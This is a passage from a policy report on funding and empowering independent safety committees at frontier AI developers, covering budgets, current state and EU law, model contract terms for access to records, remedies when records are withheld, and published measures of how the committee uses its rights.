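This budget looks modest compared with the evaluator teams of 2026. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to use six at OpenAI for questions about a single kind of misbehaviour. The committee's nine technical staff would have to cover every kind of risk, as well as incidents and contracts. METR's autumn assessment also took about 1,100 hours to answer one main question, while the example allots 800 hours to a whole release file. In 800 hours, the staff could check management's evidence but not replace it, so the budget also pays for five person-years of outside evaluation.

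A smaller developer couldn't shrink the committee's staff in proportion to its own size. With two releases, two internal deployments, one serious incident, ten minor notices and one evaluation a year, the work would still come to 4,500 hours, or three analysts, because the private sessions and random checks take as long as they do at a larger developer.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table doubles one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed, except for any extra staff, members' days or computing power the change requires.

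| Assumption doubled | New total |
|---|---|
| Pay of technical people, including evaluators | $28.1 million |
| Number of releases and internal deployments | $24.8 million |
| Computing power per task | $22.8 million |
| Number of outside evaluations | $22.3 million |
| Staff hours per release and internal deployment | $21.6 million |
| Number of serious incidents | $20.8 million |

Of all the inputs, pay has the largest effect when doubled. But a committee can find out roughly what good people cost by trying to hire some, and the $600,000 estimate is unlikely to be off by much more than a factor of two.

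The $4 million estimate for computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A committee that wanted to repeat Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, or to train copies of a model further, would soon use it up. If computing power cost ten times the estimate, the total budget would rise to about $61 million. This is a good reason to have the company supply computing power directly and keep it out of the cash budget. The rest of the budget, including its reserve, would then stay at $13.2 million even if the price of a test changed.

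The number of releases also matters, because management controls it. If the company releases models twice as often, the committee's funding should rise automatically, or the reviews will get shorter.

### Does this duplicate the company's safety team?

A developer may object that the people it already employs to test its models know far more than nine outsiders could, which is true for most of the work. The committee's staff should not design safeguards or build a second full set of evaluations. They would read about 1,200 transcripts per release and repeat a few important tests, which is a small fraction of what the safety team does.

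The committee's technical staff deliberately repeat some work that others have already done, because a second review is useful only if the reviewers examine the evidence themselves. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the quality auditors relied on the engineers' written report to avoid duplicating work, and so praised a cleaning job that had left acid on the reactor.

The complaint about repeated requests is more reasonable. Schuett describes the "assurance fatigue" that boards can suffer when several reviewers work without coordination, and Gomez and colleagues point out that audits take safety and engineering staff away from their main work. The committee's staff, internal audit and outside evaluators should share an index of the records they already hold, so that an engineer doesn't have to find the same log three times. If each hour of the committee's staff time took 15 minutes of a company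 employee's time, the total would be 2,850 hours a year, or about two full-time employees.

The committee would also hire from the same small group of specialists as the safety team. A large developer can probably lose a few of them without much harm, but at a small developer, three good analysts might be half the staff who can test for dangerous capabilities. A committee there would do better to borrow some of them for part of the year and spend more on outside evaluators.

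## Writing the rights into law and checking that they are used

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to have an independent safety committee, so a committee's staff, budget and access to records depend on what the developer agrees to provide. A drafter therefore has to write these rights into the committee's charter and contracts, and can then use existing laws to make them harder to violate.

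### What current law requires

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. The framework must cover internal governance controls, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but the developer chooses them. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that earlier California proposals would also have required third-party audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims.

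A drafter can make the committee's rights enforceable by including them in the developer's framework, which the developer is legally required to follow. If the developer ignores them, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though a large developer could easily afford that. The developer could also delete the rights from the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders would know about the change.

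New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish details of their internal governance, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that this year's amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives a new state office the power to make rules. That office might one day ask developers how their overseers get information.

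The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to what a committee needs. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for serious risks at several levels. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these are the board in its supervisory role or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal or external assurance providers. The developer must give the people responsible human, financial and computational resources, and "access to information and knowledge".

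Those resources cover almost everything discussed so far. But the Code doesn't require a separate committee, because an ordinary board can fill the supervisory role. It also doesn't specify amounts or give the overseer a right to demand records or hire experts. Developers can decline to sign the Code and show in other ways that they comply with EU law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to request information from developers since August 2, 2026, so it could presumably ask a signatory what resources its overseers receive.

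Only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, explicitly calls for a committee. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as requesting an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee would receive reports from the teams that run the safety controls and from internal and external auditors. Hearing directly from those teams would remove some of the layers between a test and the committee. However, the quoted passage does not give the committee staff, a budget or the right to request more information. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories do accept that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

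### Bills and proposals

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive outlined federal legislation based on five principles. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The plan would legally require every frontier developer to give the access that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily, so management could not simply end it after a bad report. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

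In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring each frontier developer to hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The Decoder adds that the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would keep companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. A safety committee could work within such a system by choosing from its approved evaluators.

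State legislators are also focusing on outside auditors. On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026; Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Two new California laws already set standards for AI auditors, but they don't yet require an audit of any model. The state's registry of auditors need not be fully running until January 1, 2029 (De Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

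In July, state senators in Massachusetts voted for a provision under which the most capable models would have to undergo independent testing for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision. The Senate's provision will lapse unless both chambers agree on a final text by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

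None of these proposals is known to create an internal committee with its own access, staff and budget. A legislator could still help existing committees with a one-sentence requirement that any auditor inside a developer send its full report to the safety committee when it sends one to management.

### Seven model terms

The terms below would fit in a contract between the company and the body the committee belongs to. A legislature could adopt nearly the same wording.

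**Access**

> The committee may see any record, system or model that it considers relevant to safety, including but not limited to unreleased checkpoints, full transcripts, failed tests, draft safety cases and incident logs. It may also question anyone who works for the company and have the company run a new test or analysis.

The words "it considers relevant" matter most, because they stop management from deciding what the committee needs. Congress gave the US nuclear weapons safety board similar wording, then strengthened it after the Energy Department restricted the board's access. The examples keep management from claiming that nobody had raw transcripts in mind. Courts sometimes read a list of examples as narrowing the general words, and the last sentence guards against that. The charter should also define safety to include internal deployment and bar company policies from changing the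 definition.

**Deadline**

> The company supplies an existing record within three working days of a request, or within one if the request concerns an incident or an upcoming release. For new work, the chair sets a reasonable date after hearing from the company.

Three days is a starting point for negotiation. A drafter can test it by asking how long the company's own executives wait for the same kind of record.

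Deadlines can also work against an overseer if they apply only to the review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified this problem in a proposal for mandatory government evaluations before release. Under that proposal, a developer could ship its model if the government's testers didn't finish in time.

Suppose a committee has 15 working days to review a release, and its eight analysts need 800 hours between them. Working eight hours a day, they would finish halfway through day 13. If management delivers the file on the morning of day 13, the analysts have time for only 192 hours of work. The review period should therefore start when the file is complete.

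**Refusals**

> Only the company's chief legal officer may refuse a request, and must do so in writing before the deadline. The officer must identify the record, give the reason and offer the closest alternative. If the committee has no answer by the deadline, the request counts as refused.

A named officer who signs a refusal may later have to defend it in court, and will probably think harder about it than a team that stops answering emails. The officer shouldn't be the executive whose work the committee is reviewing. The last sentence covers the likely most common kind of refusal, in which staff are helpful but never provide the record.

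**Supervised reading**

> The company may not refuse a request because a record is sensitive. If the record is too sensitive to send, the company shows it to the committee in a secure room before the same deadline. Members may bring the committee's technical staff and take notes, which stay in the room.

Members need their notes because nobody can remember a long log, and they need the technical staff because they may not understand the log. The company should also provide a secure room near each member or pay for the travel, because a part-time member who lives 2,000 miles from the only room will rarely use it.

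**No retaliation**

> The company may not punish anyone for giving information to the committee, its staff or its evaluators. Nobody may remove a member for asking questions. The company pays a member's legal costs if someone sues the member over committee work done in good faith.

Employees need this term because SB 53's whistleblower clauses don't list safety committees among the recipients of protected disclosures. Members need it too, and the charter should list the grounds for removing one, such as leaking documents or missing most meetings, and give the decision to someone outside management. The promise to pay legal costs matters most for outside panels, whose members may not have directors' insurance. Defending a claim for breach of confidentiality could easily cost more than each member's $150,000 annual pay in the worked budget.

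**Budget**

> The company pays the committee's full budget into a separate account at the start of each year. Nobody may reduce, freeze or delay it during the year, and company-wide hiring freezes do not apply to the committee. The company gives 12 months' notice of any later cut.

If management could cut the committee's budget in June, it could use the cut to respond to a bad finding from May and call it an ordinary saving. A hiring freeze would be even easier to defend, since it would apply to everyone. A fixed budget term can't prevent a smaller budget in later years, but advance notice of a cut gives the committee time to object publicly. The same rule should apply to the committee's computing power.

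**Remedy**

If the company withholds something the committee requested for a release, the release file is incomplete and the review period does not run. The committee may also notify a named regulator about any withheld record and ask a court to order the company to produce it. The company pays the committee's reasonable costs.

### What to do when the company withholds a record

| Remedy | Likely speed | Best use | Main weakness |
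|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the file as incomplete | Immediate | A record about a coming release | No effect when nothing is waiting for review |
| Notify a regulator | Weeks or months | Withheld incident logs or repeated refusals | The regulator may not be able or obliged to act |
| Seek a court order | Often months | A clear right to a specific record | Slow, costly and partly public |

The incomplete-file rule should be the default for releases. It requires nothing of the committee, and management can end the delay at any time by handing over the record. But a committee could misuse the rule by repeatedly asking for more documents. The charter can prevent this by fixing the contents of the file in advance and letting later requests pause the review only if something in the file prompted them. The chair should also be able to waive trivial gaps by written notice.

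Management could also misuse the rule by delivering millions of unsorted documents and calling the file complete. The company should therefore have to supply an index and help the committee's staff search the file.

The committee can apply the same rule to internal deployment, using the file that the company prepares before staff start using a model. Once staff are using the model, the committee has no review period left to pause and may need a regulator's help.

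The committee should notify a regulator that has power over the company. OpenAI's committee could go to California's attorney general, who already has an agreement with the nonprofit. Other committees might try New York's new office or the European Commission. A contract can free members from confidentiality for this purpose, but only a statute can make the regulator respond, for example within ten working days. The notice can be short and harmless, giving the type of record, the date of the request and the company's reason for refusing.

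Courts can order a company to produce a record, and a company director in Delaware can already ask for such an order. The contract has to specify who else may sue. The committee usually can't sue in its own name, and the directors of its parent nonprofit may not want to sue a company they also help run. Letting any two committee members bring the claim in the nonprofit's name would avoid that problem. The contract should also entitle them to an order for the record itself, because nobody could calculate the damages for a missing transcript.

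A standing arbitrator with a technical adviser would be faster than going to court. The committee and the company would choose the arbitrator before any dispute arose, and the contract would require a decision within five working days. The committee would go to court only if the company ignored the decision or seemed likely to destroy the record.

### Trade secrets

A developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, so management can reasonably fear that a part-time committee member will reveal something valuable by accident.

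Trade secret law generally still protects information after its owner shares it in confidence. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted versions for five years, so the committee can ask for those. Committee members who work for or invest in a competitor should give up the job or investment, or leave the committee.

The committee can reduce the remaining risk by asking only for what it needs. For example, staff checking whether training penalised a model's chain of thought need the relevant settings and logs, but probably not the code that makes the training fast.

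### Classified information

National security is a harder objection to answer, because a contract can't override the law. If a government agency classifies the results of a test, the company can't legally show them to a committee member who lacks a clearance. Even a member with a clearance can see them only if the agency accepts that they have a reason to.

In the United States, government officials decide what is classified, and a company can't normally classify its own test results to avoid showing them to a committee. Information about nuclear weapons is a partial exception, because US law can treat it as secret no matter who produced it. When management refuses a request because the information is classified, the charter should require it to identify the agency and the general subject, if the law permits, and to ask the agency to give access to committee members or staff with security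 clearances. They could then tell the rest of the committee whether the material changes their view of the model, without revealing what it contains.

If the agency refuses, the committee should record that it reviewed the model without this evidence. It should not treat the company's assurance as a substitute.

### Oversight and management

If the committee can see everything and order new tests, it may start to run the safety programme. Its members would then be judging their own decisions. Engineers might also wait for the committee's opinion before fixing a problem, and executives could blame the committee when something went wrong.

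The terms above let the committee obtain information, but not tell company staff how to train a model or which safeguard to build. When the committee asks for a test, it should specify the question the test should answer and leave any fixes to management. Its own staff can attend technical meetings to listen and ask about the evidence, but should not vote or approve plans.

The line between asking for evidence and pushing for a particular solution will sometimes blur. An engineer who has heard the same question from the committee three times will probably treat it as an instruction. A written log of requests helps show which the committee was doing. Management should be free to decline a solution the committee pushes for and explain why. For part-time members, knowing too little about a company seems a greater danger than taking it over, because it is more likely.

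### Measures an outsider could use

A charter can give a committee strong rights that it never uses. The committee, not management, should therefore publish a few figures each year on how it has used those rights. Most of these figures would reveal nothing about the models.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests made, answered and refused | Hardly any requests | Management may have answered with summaries |
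| Days to answer, including the longest wait | Long waits before releases | An average can hide a few serious delays |
| Private sessions, and how many staff attended | The same few managers each time | A session may last only ten minutes |
| Money and computing power received and used | Large unspent amounts | Travel and members' fees also count as spending |
| Findings that did not originate with management | None all year | Trivial findings can inflate the total |

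If management refuses none of a committee's requests, it may be cooperating fully, or the committee may be asking only for things it knows it will get. Readers therefore need to know how many requests the committee made and roughly what they were for. A committee that made 80 requests and was refused six times is probably doing more than one that made three and was never refused.

Average waiting times can also mislead. Suppose management answers 45 requests in two days each and another five in 90 days each. The median wait is two days and the mean is 10.8, but the five slow answers may be the only ones that mattered. The committee should publish the longest wait and the number of requests still open.

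Findings that did not originate with management are the best evidence that the committee adds something. A finding should count only if the committee, its staff, an evaluator or an employee speaking in confidence identified it before management reported it, and someone later confirmed it. The 2001 observation about the leak by the review board at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant would not have counted, because the plant's staff already knew about it. The committee should also publish how many of these findings led the company to change something.

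With a little more data, outsiders could estimate how many problems management fails to report. Suppose management reports 20 problems in a year. The committee's staff independently check random samples and find ten problems, eight of which management also reported. Management reported 80 percent of the problems that staff found. If it reported the same share of all problems, the total would be 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25, and management failed to report about five.

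Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It works only if the two searches are independent and every problem is equally easy to find. Obvious problems are easier for both sides to find, so the true total is probably higher than 25. The estimate is also very rough because the staff had only ten findings. One more match would lower it to about 22, and one fewer would raise it to about 29.

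Public information about OpenAI's committee would fill very little of the table. Its chair mentioned two formal delays in testimony, but the public doesn't know how many requests the committee made, how long the answers took or how much the committee spent.
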